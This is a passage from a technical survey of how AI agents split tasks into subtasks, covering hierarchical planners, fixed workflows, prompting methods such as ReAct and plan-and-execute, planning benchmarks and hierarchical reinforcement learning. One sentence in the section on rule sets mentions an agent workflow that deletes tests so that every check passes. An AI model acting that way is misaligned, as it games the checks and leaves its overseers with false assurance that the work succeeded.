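| The model | One | 31 | 54.2% | 73.2% |
| The model | Several | 4 | 54.5% | 62.2% |

Fixed sequences of plain model calls did worst. Fixed sequences with several agents inside the steps had the highest median and the best single result, but there were only five such systems. The systems also used different models, and some of the plain sequences ran on very early ones, so the table can't isolate the effect of the workflow.

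Agentless, a simple pipeline, originally beat agents that planned their own repairs. By July 2025, however, its best version solved 50.8% of the bugs, while the best single agent without a fixed workflow solved 73.2%. The leaderboard study suggests that better reasoning in newer models had reduced the need for elaborate scaffolding.

Kozuchi Agent, which works in strict phases, was still competitive in April 2026, when it ranked 12th among 135 entries by solving 74.8% of the same 500 bugs. It used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that Fujitsu ran on its own computers. The difference between its score and that of OpenHands, a less constrained agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, was not statistically significant. But Kozuchi Agent made eight attempts at each bug and chose among them by running every attempt's tests on every patch. A single attempt solved 67.7% of the bugs on average. Bahrami and colleagues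 did not test the agent without the phases to measure their contribution, and they write that the structure "does not make the agent more capable by itself". They use it to keep long runs orderly and easy to audit.

Companies often choose fixed workflows for similar reasons. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found predefined workflows in 16 of 20 case studies. In one, the agent always looks up insurance coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks, with some freedom inside each step. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. This is evidence of what companies trust, but it doesn't show that a freer agent would have done worse.

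A fixed order is easiest to justify when the stages of a job are stable. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), about assigning customs codes to goods, cites more consistent results, easier debugging and tighter control of costs. *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026) argues against a fixed order for complex engineering, where nobody can list all the paths the work might take.

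### The labour of writing rules

SHOP2 shows that good rules can be very effective but take a lot of work to write. At the 2002 International Planning Competition, it solved 899 of 904 problems, more than any of the other 13 planners. Nau and colleagues report that they spent "a great deal of effort" on its methods. Another team, whose planner also relied on hand-written knowledge, skipped some versions of the problems because it lacked time to write the rules, according to *TALplanner in IPC-2002* (2011).

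Writing rules by hand can also introduce mistakes. At the 2000 competition, the developers of SHOP2's predecessor wrote their descriptions of the problems entirely by hand and made mistakes in two sets. The planner returned incorrect solutions, and the judges disqualified it from both sets. A proof that the planning procedure is correct doesn't rule out such errors, because the proof holds only if the descriptions are correct. For SHOP2, the team wrote a program to translate the competition's descriptions, then added by hand its knowledge of how to solve the problems.

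Developers also have to maintain the rules. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) observes that they must keep updating a predefined workflow's logic by hand, whereas they can redirect a freer agent in plain language. The calendar repair needed a new method for outdated libraries, and it would need another for a faulty configuration file.

Separate stages make some changes easier. When *BLAgent* (2026) replaced only the fault-finding stage of Agentless, the number of bugs Agentless fixed rose from 83 to 102 out of 300. Fujitsu moved Kozuchi Agent from Python to Java without changing its phases. The agent placed fourth of 42 systems on a Java test, although it solved only 41 of 128 bugs. Other researchers have tried to reduce the work of writing rules by learning HTN methods from data, or by having a language model write the rules during the run, as *XAgents* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2024)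 does.

### Are rules readable only while they are few?

Large sets of rules are hard to read as a whole. Ten yes-or-no branches in a row create 1,024 possible routes, and twenty create more than a million. Some workflows in *Measuring Agents in Production* have over 20 subtasks. Xavier and colleagues built their tool partly because developers struggle to find a missing connection in a large graph by eye.

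But people rarely need to read every route, because they can understand a finished plan by reading only the methods that produced it. The calendar plan used three methods, and it could still use just those three if the collection grew to 3,000. SHOP2 can also print a message whenever it enters or leaves a chosen method, which helps a developer find the one that went wrong.

As the rules multiply, people lose the ability to predict how they will combine. Erol and colleagues identify interactions between compound tasks as the most difficult part of HTN planning. Software can search for bad combinations in graphs that no person could read, but only for the kinds that someone has specified. For example, a workflow with a step that can delete tests can pass every check if no developer has written a rule against deleting them.

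## How does a language model split a task when prompted?

A developer can prompt a model to split a task by requesting step-by-step reasoning, requesting a plan, or including worked examples. Adopting or dropping a method takes only edits to the prompt and a little code. The main methods date from 2022 and 2023 and differ mostly in how much of the plan the model generates before it receives any results.

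### Splitting within one reply

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to do this by putting worked examples in the prompt. With eight examples, Google's PaLM 540B achieved the highest accuracy reported at the time on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A later variant replaces the examples with the instruction "Let's think step by step".

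Given the calendar bug from earlier sections, the model might reason that 29 February exists only in leap years, that the program probably adds a year to the date without checking, and that a check would prevent the crash. The model never lists these steps as subtasks, and it can't open a file to test its guess.

A language model can also leave steps out. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined GPT-3's answers to 100 arithmetic problems under the "step by step" prompt and found missing steps in 12, calculation errors in 7 and misunderstandings in 27. They then told the model to "devise a plan" and "carry out the plan", still in one reply. Average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems rose from 70.4% to 72.9%, and to 76.7% when the prompt also told the model to extract the relevant variables and calculate intermediate results.

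A plan-and-solve reply to the calendar bug would start with a list of steps: find the code that handles dates, work out what it does on 29 February, and write a fix. A person can check this list for gaps.

### Answering easier questions first

Least-to-most prompting spreads the work over several calls. In the method of Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the first call turns the problem into a list of simpler questions. The model then answers them in order, and each prompt includes the earlier questions and answers. For the calendar, the questions might be:

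1. Which function handles dates?
2. What does that function do with 29 February?
3. What change would stop the crash?

The third question is much easier when the answers to the first two are already in the prompt.

Zhou and colleagues wanted models to solve problems longer than the examples in their prompts. In one test, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The worked solutions in the prompt used lists of two and three words. On lists of four words, least-to-most prompting was right 94.0% of the time and chain of thought 84.2%. On lists of twelve, the figures were 74.0% and 31.8%. The model split every list correctly, and most of its errors came from dropping or adding a letter when it joined the letters.

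These lists all divide in the same way, and the researchers showed the model how to divide them. Bug reports vary more, so a few examples can't cover all the ways to divide a repair.

### Acting between thoughts

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. An ordinary agent chooses from a set of actions, such as searches and edits. ReAct adds the option of writing a "thought", which can be any text. A thought doesn't affect the outside world or return new information, but the software adds it to the context, so the model can use it when making later choices.

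A ReAct agent might repair the calendar like this:

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| The crash involves a date, so look at the date code. | Search the files for "add_year" | One match, in `dates.py` |
| Check whether this function causes the crash. | Run it on 29 February | It works correctly |
| The fault must be somewhere else. | Open the error log | The error comes from an outdated library |
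| Update the library and test again. | Update the library and run the tests | All tests pass |

In the original experiments, ReAct had mixed results against chain of thought, even though only ReAct could search Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, ReAct scored 27.4% and chain of thought scored 29.4%. On a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain of thought scored 56.3%.

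The two methods also failed for different reasons. When Yao and colleagues examined a sample of HotpotQA failures by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 16% of chain of thought's failures and 47% of ReAct's, including some runs that got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that found nothing useful.

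*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ReAct succeeds on simulated household chores because the examples in the prompt closely resemble the task, not because the model alternates between thought and action.

### Planning first, then executing

Plan-and-execute uses one call to write the whole plan and a separate call for each subtask. In the version Liu and colleagues tested in *Select-Then-Decompose*, the planning prompt tells the model not to solve anything. Each subtask call receives the original question, the earlier results and one subtask.

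The plan can be a numbered list or a dependency graph. For a graph, the planner writes structured text that names each subtask's dependencies. Without the descriptions, the earlier calendar graph would look like this:

```
[
  {"id": "locate",    "dependencies": []},
  {"id": "reproduce", "dependencies": ["locate"]},
  {"id": "patch",     "dependencies": ["locate"]},
  {"id": "validate",  "dependencies": ["reproduce", "patch"]}
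]
```

Software can read this format and start each subtask once its dependencies have finished.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, planning once can cost less than ReAct, which sends the whole history to the model at every step. A cheaper model may also be able to carry out the plan. The usual design includes a way to replan if a step fails.

*Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) reports tests of MLDT, an agent that follows a fixed plan. MLDT's success rate fell almost to zero when the plan's assumptions did not hold. But it abandoned hopeless attempts sooner than more adaptive agents, which made it faster on average in several moderately difficult tests.

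A planner can also add to the graph as results arrive. *DAGent* (2026) compares two versions of a research agent running on the model Qwen3-32B. One version drew up a broad graph and revised it later, while the other added subtasks only after evaluating the evidence so far. On three benchmarks, the first version used 18% to 40% more tokens and scored 4.0 to 5.3 points lower, partly because some branches it had planned early turned out to be redundant.

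### Splitting only after a failure

All the methods so far split a task without first checking whether it needs splitting. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, let the executor try the whole task first. The planner steps in only if the executor fails, and the same rule then applies to each subtask:

```
def solve(task, depth=1):
    if executor_succeeds(task):
        return True
    if depth == max_depth:
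        return False
    subtasks, logic = plan(task)
    if logic == "AND":
        return all(solve(s, depth + 1) for s in subtasks)
    return any(solve(s, depth + 1) for s in subtasks)
```

"AND" means every subtask must succeed, and "OR" means one is enough. Suppose the executor fails to repair the calendar. The planner might split the job into "reproduce the crash" AND "fix the cause". If the executor completes the first subtask, the planner doesn't split it further. If the executor fails at the second, the planner might split it into "correct the date code" OR "update the library", and the agent would try updating the library only if correcting the code didn't work.

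Prasad and colleagues compared ADaPT with other methods, all using GPT-3.5, on simulated household chores, online shopping and crafting items from Minecraft recipes. In Reflexion, one of the alternatives, the model writes notes on what went wrong and then repeats the whole task.

| Method | Chores | Shopping | Crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Plan-and-execute | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
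| Reflexion | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

Extra attempts don't explain the difference. ADaPT made about as many model calls as Reflexion, and retrying ReAct raised its score on chores to only 47.8%. ADaPT also split harder tasks further: its successful runs used an average of 1.9 levels of splitting for two-level recipes and 2.8 for three-level ones.

The method depends on the executor's report of whether it succeeded. If the executor wrongly reports that the crash is fixed, the planner doesn't split the task. Prasad and colleagues found that these reports closely matched the true results, but their test environments described the effect of each action in text. A coding agent can get similar feedback by running tests.

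### The same patterns in current agents

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer, produce a chain of thought without a special prompt. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that these models do some of the search among alternatives internally, at a higher cost and with limited transparency. Yang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can also make their reasoning longer than necessary. Because reasoning models already do part of what the prompting methods were meant to add, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compares those methods on models without reasoning training. A later section covers whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer.

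Most agents now use ReAct's cycle of reasoning, acting and reading the result as their basic loop. Many designs add a plan on top of it. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a hybrid that plans at a high level and runs ReAct within each step. It reports that LangGraph, a framework for building agents, recommends this pattern. An orchestrator with subagents works in much the same way, but a whole agent carries out each subtask.

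Researchers still build agents with a fixed plan. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a planner receives the goal and a screenshot of the first web page, and writes its plan once. A separate executor can then take up to 30 actions to reach the goal.

ADaPT tries the whole task before splitting it. This resembles Anthropic's advice to add subagents when a single agent performs measurably worse, though in Anthropic's case a developer decides before the run whether to add them.

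### Six methods compared

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these methods, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They tested direct answering and five ways of splitting a task on five benchmarks:

- **Arithmetic:** GSM8K
- **Competition maths:** the hardest problems from four areas of a set called MATH
- **Code:** the short programming tasks of HumanEval
- **Stories:** writing a story that includes the answers to five or ten trivia questions
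- **Reading:** HotpotQA, this time with the relevant articles supplied

The table gives scores averaged over five runs. The last column is the number of tokens per question, averaged over the six question sets.

| Method | Arithmetic | Maths | Code | Stories (5) | Stories (10) | Reading | Average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8 | 17.1 | 83.6 | 46.5 | 51.4 | 60.3 | 48.6 | 540 |
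| Chain of thought | 93.5 | 50.1 | 86.2 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 63.2 | 65.6 | 814 |
| Plan-and-solve | 92.1 | 49.4 | 84.5 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 62.1 | 64.7 | 914 |
| ReAct | 91.6 | 44.7 | 89.9 | 61.5 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 67.3 | 4,281 |
| Plan-and-execute (chain) | 92.5 | 52.1 | 82.5 | 62.5 | 54.3 | 63.0 | 67.8 | 9,420 |
| Plan-and-execute (graph) | 90.8 | 48.0 | 84.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 65.2 | 69.4 | 4,460 |

Direct answering scored poorly mainly on arithmetic and maths, because its prompt limited the model to giving the final answer. The other five methods' average scores are within five points of one another. No method scored highest on every task. Liu and colleagues suggest that maths suits a single line of reasoning, that code benefits from repeated revision, and that stories are easier when the model handles each part in a separate call.

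Token use varied much more than the scores. Liu and colleagues estimate that the graph method used about four times as many tokens as single-call methods. Depending on the task, it used between four and seven times as many as plan-and-solve, the single-call method with the highest token use. Plan-and-execute with a chain used more than ten times as many on the five-question stories and about 20 times as many on the ten-question stories, where it still scored almost ten points below the graph method.

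Surprisingly, the graph method used fewer calls than the chain method, and the prompts may explain why. The graph prompt included a sample plan with three subtasks, and the model may have copied its length. The method averaged 4.0 to 4.2 calls on every set of questions, one for the plan and about three for subtasks. The chain prompt didn't set a length, and that method's average ranged from 5.1 to 8.4 calls. Each subtask in the sample plan also depended on the one before it, so the plan was really a chain. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the graph structure caused the better results.

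It is also weak evidence about agents that use tools, because none of the methods had any. Even with ReAct, the model wrote the "results" itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that this explains why ReAct lost its lead in a second test, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded answers to open-ended questions. Chain of thought scored 6.76 out of 10 for coding in that test, and ReAct scored 6.35. The graph method still did best on writing and role-play.

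### Stronger planner or stronger executor?

Plan-and-execute lets a developer use different models for planning and executing, so the developer has to decide which job gets the better model. Liu and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, in all nine planner-executor pairings on the maths problems. A larger executor improved accuracy much more than a larger planner did. Executors trained for reasoning also did better than ordinary ones at every size. They therefore recommend prioritising a strong executor and using a planner that can follow basic instructions.

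*PEAR* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for agents that use tools. The system scored around 50% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash as executor. It scored only about 30% with Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, even with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor.

The tasks probably explain the difference. A plan for a maths problem can be as vague as "set up the equation, then solve it", which leaves the difficult work to the executor. When a job involves several tools, the planner has to choose the right steps, and an executor that sees only its own subtask can't easily correct a bad choice. In the calendar example, the planner could overlook the library and waste an excellent programmer's work.

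A strong planner can still help a weak executor. Prasad and colleagues found that on practice versions of the household chores, the open model LLaMA-2-70B succeeded 20.4% of the time alone and 43.3% with GPT-3.5 as its planner. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the success rate was 58.3%.

### Can a model choose the right method?

Because the best method varied by task, Liu and colleagues built a system that chooses one for each question. It works in three stages:

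1. **Select.** The model considers whether the task has clear logical steps, needs repeated attempts or involves gathering varied information, and then picks one of the six methods.
2. **Execute.** The system runs that method.
3. **Validate.** The model rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. Below 0.7, the system tries again, starting with direct answering and moving on to a random single-call method. It makes at most three attempts.

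The system usually settled on methods that needed little computation, and about 85% of its final answers came from a single call. Its average score was about 69, nearly the same as the graph method's, but it used only 37% as many tokens. On the programming tasks, it scored 88.6%. Removing the validation stage lowered that score to 86.0%. Choosing the first method at random instead lowered it to 87.2% and more than tripled the number of tokens used.

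The reported figures seem to cover only the execution stage, so the real saving is probably smaller. Selecting, executing and validating take at least three calls, but the reported averages are between 1.1 and 2.3 calls per question. On the reading questions, direct answering used 1,349 tokens, mostly to read the articles. The selection and validation prompts would each include those articles again, so the system's reported total of 1,640 tokens seems too low to cover all three stages.

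A test on newer models gives less reason to choose a method for each task. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, which are more capable than GPT-4o-mini but not among the strongest models of 2026. The agents worked on household chores, two sets of web tasks and the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified. They used four patterns: a fixed plan, a plan revised after each step, an orchestrator with workers, and a search that carries out several complete plans and picks the best outcome.

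On software repair, the orchestrator did best with all three models:

| Model | ReAct | ReAct with a plan in its context | Orchestrator with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 29.0% |

Giving ReAct a plan to read made little difference for two of the models, but software that ran each subtask in turn helped all three. A later section covers how often agents follow the plans they write. On the other benchmarks, the best pattern depended on both the model and the task.

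In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, letting the model choose a pattern for each task produced worse results than using the single best pattern for every task. Even perfect choices, meaning a successful pattern for each task whenever one existed, would have added little on three of the benchmarks, where retrying the best single pattern three times came within three percentage points of the same score. Much of the apparent benefit of matching the method to the task may therefore come from having several attempts.

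### Common faults in prompted plans

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models plan, separately from how well they execute. In one part, the model wrote a complete plan with all its tool calls. In another, it saw a partly finished job and chose the next one to three actions. Another model graded the results. The table covers four of the 12 models. One plan can contain several faults.

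| Model | Whole plan correct | Missing subtasks | Broken constraints | Faulty logic | Next actions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 33.5% | 43.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 4.5% | 24.4% | 11.4% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 6.5% | 16.7% | 6.9% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o's plans often skipped subtasks, but those of the three newer models rarely did. The newer models' plans still broke constraints fairly often. For example, a user might ask the model to repair a calendar without changing saved appointments, and the model might plan a sensible repair that converts them all to a new format.

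Irrelevant tools also made models plan less accurately. When Sun and colleagues added two to ten tools that looked useful but weren't, the share of GPT-5's complete plans that were correct fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its accuracy in choosing the next actions fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%. A complete plan requires many tool choices, so errors compound.

Models also write plans for tasks that can't be done. When the researchers removed a tool the task required, GPT-5 declined the task 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16%. A language model can nearly always produce something that looks like a plan, whereas the hierarchical planners described in the previous section stop without a plan when no method fits.

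Criticism can repair some of these faults. In one simulated environment, three models revised their plans after Gemini 3 Pro reviewed them, and following the revised plans raised scores by 3.4 to 5.5 points out of 100 over following the originals. Reviewing single steps was less useful. When six open models criticised their own choice of next action without a list of typical errors to look for, five became less accurate, by about 7 to 11 points.

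Some plans fail because software can't read them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the two smaller Qwen2.5 models often broke the required format. Versions trained for reasoning did better at those sizes, but at the largest size the reasoning model produced more invalid plans than the ordinary one. A program can easily detect an unreadable plan or a circular dependency and ask for a new plan, but it is harder for it to detect that a well-formatted plan leaves out an important test.

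Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the result. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-3 to extract the variables and numbers from a problem but didn't ask for a plan, it did worse than with "Let's think step by step". *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting* found that replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect ReAct's performance. The same prompt can also produce different plans, because models usually generate text with some randomness. The planner in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* uses this randomness to get a variety of plans.

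A plan that avoids all these faults may still fail. On the household chores, Oota and colleagues had a model grade each plan's quality from 0 to 3, and the grades were almost unrelated to whether the agent succeeded. DeepSeek completed the most tasks with the pattern whose plans were rated lowest.

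## How can an agent learn subtasks that have no names?

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent learns short behaviours and when to use each one. It can learn the behaviours from rewards or recorded examples, so nobody has to describe them in words, and a subtask may exist only as numbers in a neural network. Most of this research uses mazes, video games and simulated robots, not the language-model agents of the earlier sections.

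### Options

The standard formulation is the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced. An option has three parts:

- a set of states where it may start
- a policy that chooses actions while the option runs
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability of stopping in each state

The paper's example is an option for opening a door. It can start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. For the calendar bug, a "patch" option could start once the agent has located the fault, edit files and run tests, and end when the tests pass. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so an agent can choose among actions and longer options in the same way.

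To choose well, the agent estimates Q(s, o), the total reward it can expect if it starts option o in state s and makes the best choices afterwards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When an option has run for k steps and stopped in state s', the agent updates its estimate:

```
target   = r + γ^k × max Q(s', o')
Q(s, o)  ← Q(s, o) + α × (target − Q(s, o))
```

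Here r is the discounted reward collected along the way, "max" picks the best option available in s', and α sets how far the estimate moves towards the target.

Suppose a robot in a maze chooses "go to the east doorway" and arrives after five steps without collecting any reward. The discount factor is 0.9, and the best option at the doorway has an estimated value of 0.8. The target is 0.9^5 × 0.8, or about 0.47. If the old estimate was 0 and the learning rate α is 0.5, the new estimate is about 0.24. This single update raises the estimated value of a choice made five steps before the doorway. An agent that learned about single steps would update only the last step before the doorway on its first walk, and would need more walks to learn that the starting point was valuable.

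Sutton and colleagues showed the benefit of planning with options in a maze of four rooms, using options they had written for walking to each doorway. When the goal was in a doorway, two rounds of planning with these options gave accurate values for the whole maze, whereas with single actions accurate values spread by only one cell per round. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the planner needed single actions as well as the doorway options. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a robot whose rigid door-opening skill may fail at a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

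### Learning options from reward, and how they collapse

The option-critic method (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016, *The Option-Critic Architecture*) learns each option's policy and stopping rule from the task's reward, so the designer chooses only the number of options. At each state, the method compares the value of continuing the current option with the average value of the options the agent might choose next. If continuing is worth 0.5 and choosing again is worth 0.6, training makes the option more likely to stop there, and it does the opposite if continuing is worth more.

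In the four-room maze, agents with four or eight options learned to end them most often near the doorways, although nobody had marked the doorways as useful. When Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 attempts, their agent recovered faster than two agents that used only single actions.

Learned options often collapse, however. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes two forms of collapse: one option does the whole task, or the agent switches options at every step. Both can earn full reward. A single option's policy can choose any action in any state, so it can solve the whole task and leave the other options unused. An agent that switches at every step is choosing actions one at a time, which can also solve the task.

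The option-critic stopping rule can encourage the agent to switch options constantly. If the agent always chooses the option with the highest estimated value, the current option's value can at most equal that of the next choice. Training then never makes stopping less likely, and it makes stopping more likely wherever another option has even a slightly higher estimated value. Researchers usually add terms to the training objective that favour using several options and running each for longer.

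### Subgoals as directions

FeUdal Networks split a game-playing agent into two networks, a "manager" that sets a goal and a "worker" that chooses the actions. The goal is a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction in the manager's learned representation of the game. The worker earns extra reward when the game's state moves in that direction, while the manager learns from the game's own reward. In the experiments, the manager looked ten steps ahead.

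To see how the extra reward works, suppose the goal is just two numbers, (0.6, 0.8). If the state changes by (3, 4), it has moved in exactly that direction, so the similarity score is 1. A change of (4, −3) is at right angles to the goal and scores 0.

People can't tell from the numbers (0.6, 0.8) alone whether the goal means "climb the ladder" or "avoid the skull". Rotating every state and goal by the same angle would change the numbers but not the scores. The vector has meaning only in relation to the network's other vectors, so people have to work out a description by experiment.

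### Options from the shape of the environment

Reward gives little guidance in games where the player must make hundreds of correct moves before scoring. Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), instead derives options from how the game's situations connect. It learns features of the screen that change slowly as it plays. In a game with two rooms joined by a doorway, one feature might be low in the first room and high in the second. An option that earns reward for raising this feature learns to go through the doorway, and a second option learns to go back.

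Some slow features are useless, such as a countdown clock that the player can't affect. Wayfarer therefore trains its representation to focus on what its own actions change. Each option has its own reward and stops with a fixed probability at every step, so Wayfarer doesn't have to learn when to stop.

Within the first 6% of training on the detective game *Private Eye*, one option led the player to a gun needed to solve the case. Reaching the gun one action at a time takes about 600 correct decisions. Across ten difficult Atari games, options raised Wayfarer's median score to about 2.5 times that of a version without them, but raised the mean by only 21%. No agent in the comparison scored above zero in *Pitfall!*.

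In one run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, Wayfarer used options heavily just after discovering a room, then relied more on single actions as the room became familiar. Lintunen and Machado interpret this as the agent absorbing what it learned from the options into its ordinary policy. If so, an observer would find fewer distinct subtasks in the agent's behaviour as it became more skilled.

### Labelling a subtask afterwards

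The simplest way to label an option is to watch it run. Wayfarer's options have only numbers, but Lintunen and Machado could see that option 9 moved right and down ladders, while option 8 moved left and used ropes. They took both options from a point in training when the agent had seen only the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Both behaved the same way in rooms that were new to the agent, which supports the labels. Still, a label describes only the behaviour people watched, and the option may act differently in another situation.

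To interpret their goal vectors, Vezhnevets and colleagues searched each run for the later moment that best matched a goal. The matches clustered at useful waypoints in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. In a submarine game, they held a random goal fixed and made a heat map of where the submarine went. Different goals sent it to different parts of the screen.

If the vector is inside a model that also produces words, researchers can use the model's vocabulary to interpret it. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes projecting vectors from a robot's control model onto the vocabulary to see which words they make more likely. This works because those vectors are in the same space that the model uses to produce words. The method wouldn't work on a FeUdal manager, which has no vocabulary.

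None of these methods guarantees a useful description. Klissarov and colleagues note that only some hierarchical methods produce behaviour people can interpret. A sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" is much easier to follow than the forces at a robot's joints, but a learned option may not match anything people have a phrase for.

### Subtasks inside sequence models

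A model trained only to predict the next action can also develop subtasks internally. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained such models on records of agents that visited coloured squares in a set order. One version used a simple grid, and the other a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The records didn't state which square an agent was heading for, but a simple classifier could partly recover this subgoal from the grid model's internal activity, with about 50% accuracy in the later layers.

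The researchers then froze this model and attached a second network, the metacontroller, which changes the first model's internal activity. It represents each subtask as a code, z, and uses a gate, β, to decide when to replace it:

```
z_now = β × z_new + (1 − β) × z_before
```

The old code stays in place when β is near 0, and a new code replaces it when β is near 1. The metacontroller learned by helping the frozen model predict the recorded actions, and during this training it had access to the whole record, including later events. The gate learned to stay closed most of the time and open when the agent's subgoal changed, although nobody had labelled those moments.

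Finally, Kobayashi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose codes instead of individual actions. The grid test required six subgoals in a row, twice as many as in the training records, and gave a reward only for completing all of them. Sampling actions from the original model succeeded about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning almost never had a success to learn from. Both it and CompILE, an earlier hierarchical method, failed to learn the task within a million attempts. The agent that chose codes reached a high success rate, partly because it had to make only a few decisions, each covering many actions.

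Both forms of collapse reappeared when the researchers changed the design. When they trained the metacontroller and the original model together, the gate usually opened only once, at the start. When they forced the gate to open at every step, the agent started with a fairly high success rate but did not improve. Freezing the original model preserved the subtasks it had already learned, and letting the gate stay closed allowed each subtask to last more than one step.

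The researchers labelled codes by collecting those that were active when the ant reached a particular colour, then inserting them in new situations. Inserting a "go to blue" code raised the rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%, so the label describes a real effect, but the ant still missed blue in most trials. The codes came from noisy samples in other mazes, which may explain some of the misses.

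The experiments used small models and tasks built from clear subgoals, and Kobayashi and colleagues leave tests on large language models to future work. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (2026) represents chunks of actions with codes from a learned table. Every chunk has the same length, so chunks can't shrink to single actions, but a chunk can end before a subtask is complete. The codes are easy to count, but each one still needs a description.

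### Naming the subtasks first

In another approach, a language model names the subtasks, and reinforcement learning only trains the agent to carry them out. (The next section covers training that teaches a model to write its own subgoals in words, as in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026).) Two recent robotics papers use named subtasks in different ways.

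In *StructRL*, Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained simulated kitchen robots. Before training, Claude Opus 4.8 divided each command into subtasks and put them in order. For packing a lunch, the robot must open the box, add the chicken and the apple in either order, and then close the box. Claude had to leave out any step that software couldn't check, such as "approach box", or that didn't show progress by itself, such as "open gripper". Fixed rules then turned each remaining subtask into a yes-or-no test of the simulator's state.

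The robot earns a reward for each subtask only once, and only after completing everything that must come before it. Closing an empty lunch box earns nothing. Faster work earns more:

```
reward = 0.6 / (1 + time taken / usual time in demonstrations)
```

A robot that matches the usual time earns 0.3, and one that takes three times as long earns 0.15. Completing the whole task earns a further 2.0.

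Yin and colleagues tested two robot control models on 16 long kitchen tasks. Each had already learned from human demonstrations.

| Control model | Demonstrations only | Best other reinforcement learning method | StructRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.5 | 38.6% | 41.5% | 49.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% | 41.9% | 45.8% |

The rewards for verified subtasks produced most of the improvement, while the rules about order and speed added less. The language model ran only before training, which took about 48 hours on 32 A100 graphics processors.

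In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o write the subtasks as short phrases, such as "grasp object". GPT-4o also wrote two Python functions. One identifies the current subtask from the robot's situation, and the other, Φ, measures progress through the whole task. At each step, the robot receives a reward of γ × Φ(after) − Φ(before), plus a bonus if it completes the task.

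This formula stops the robot from gaining reward by repeating the same progress. With γ = 0.9, moving from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a reward of 0.14, and moving back gives −0.24. Zhang and colleagues prove that the progress reward doesn't change which policies are best for the original task. In two difficult simulated tasks, removing an object from a hole and standing a peg upright, their method succeeded nearly every time, while the methods they compared it with succeeded less than 15% of the time.

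In StructRL, the subtask names affect only the reward. The robot receives the original command, so the list of subtasks isn't evidence that its network has a separate step for opening the box, although the tests can record when the box opens. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the policy receives a numerical encoding of the current subtask's name at every time step, so the name can directly affect what the robot does. In both systems, the neural network determines the movements within each subtask, and those movements have no written description.

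## How does reinforcement learning train a language model to hand out subtasks?

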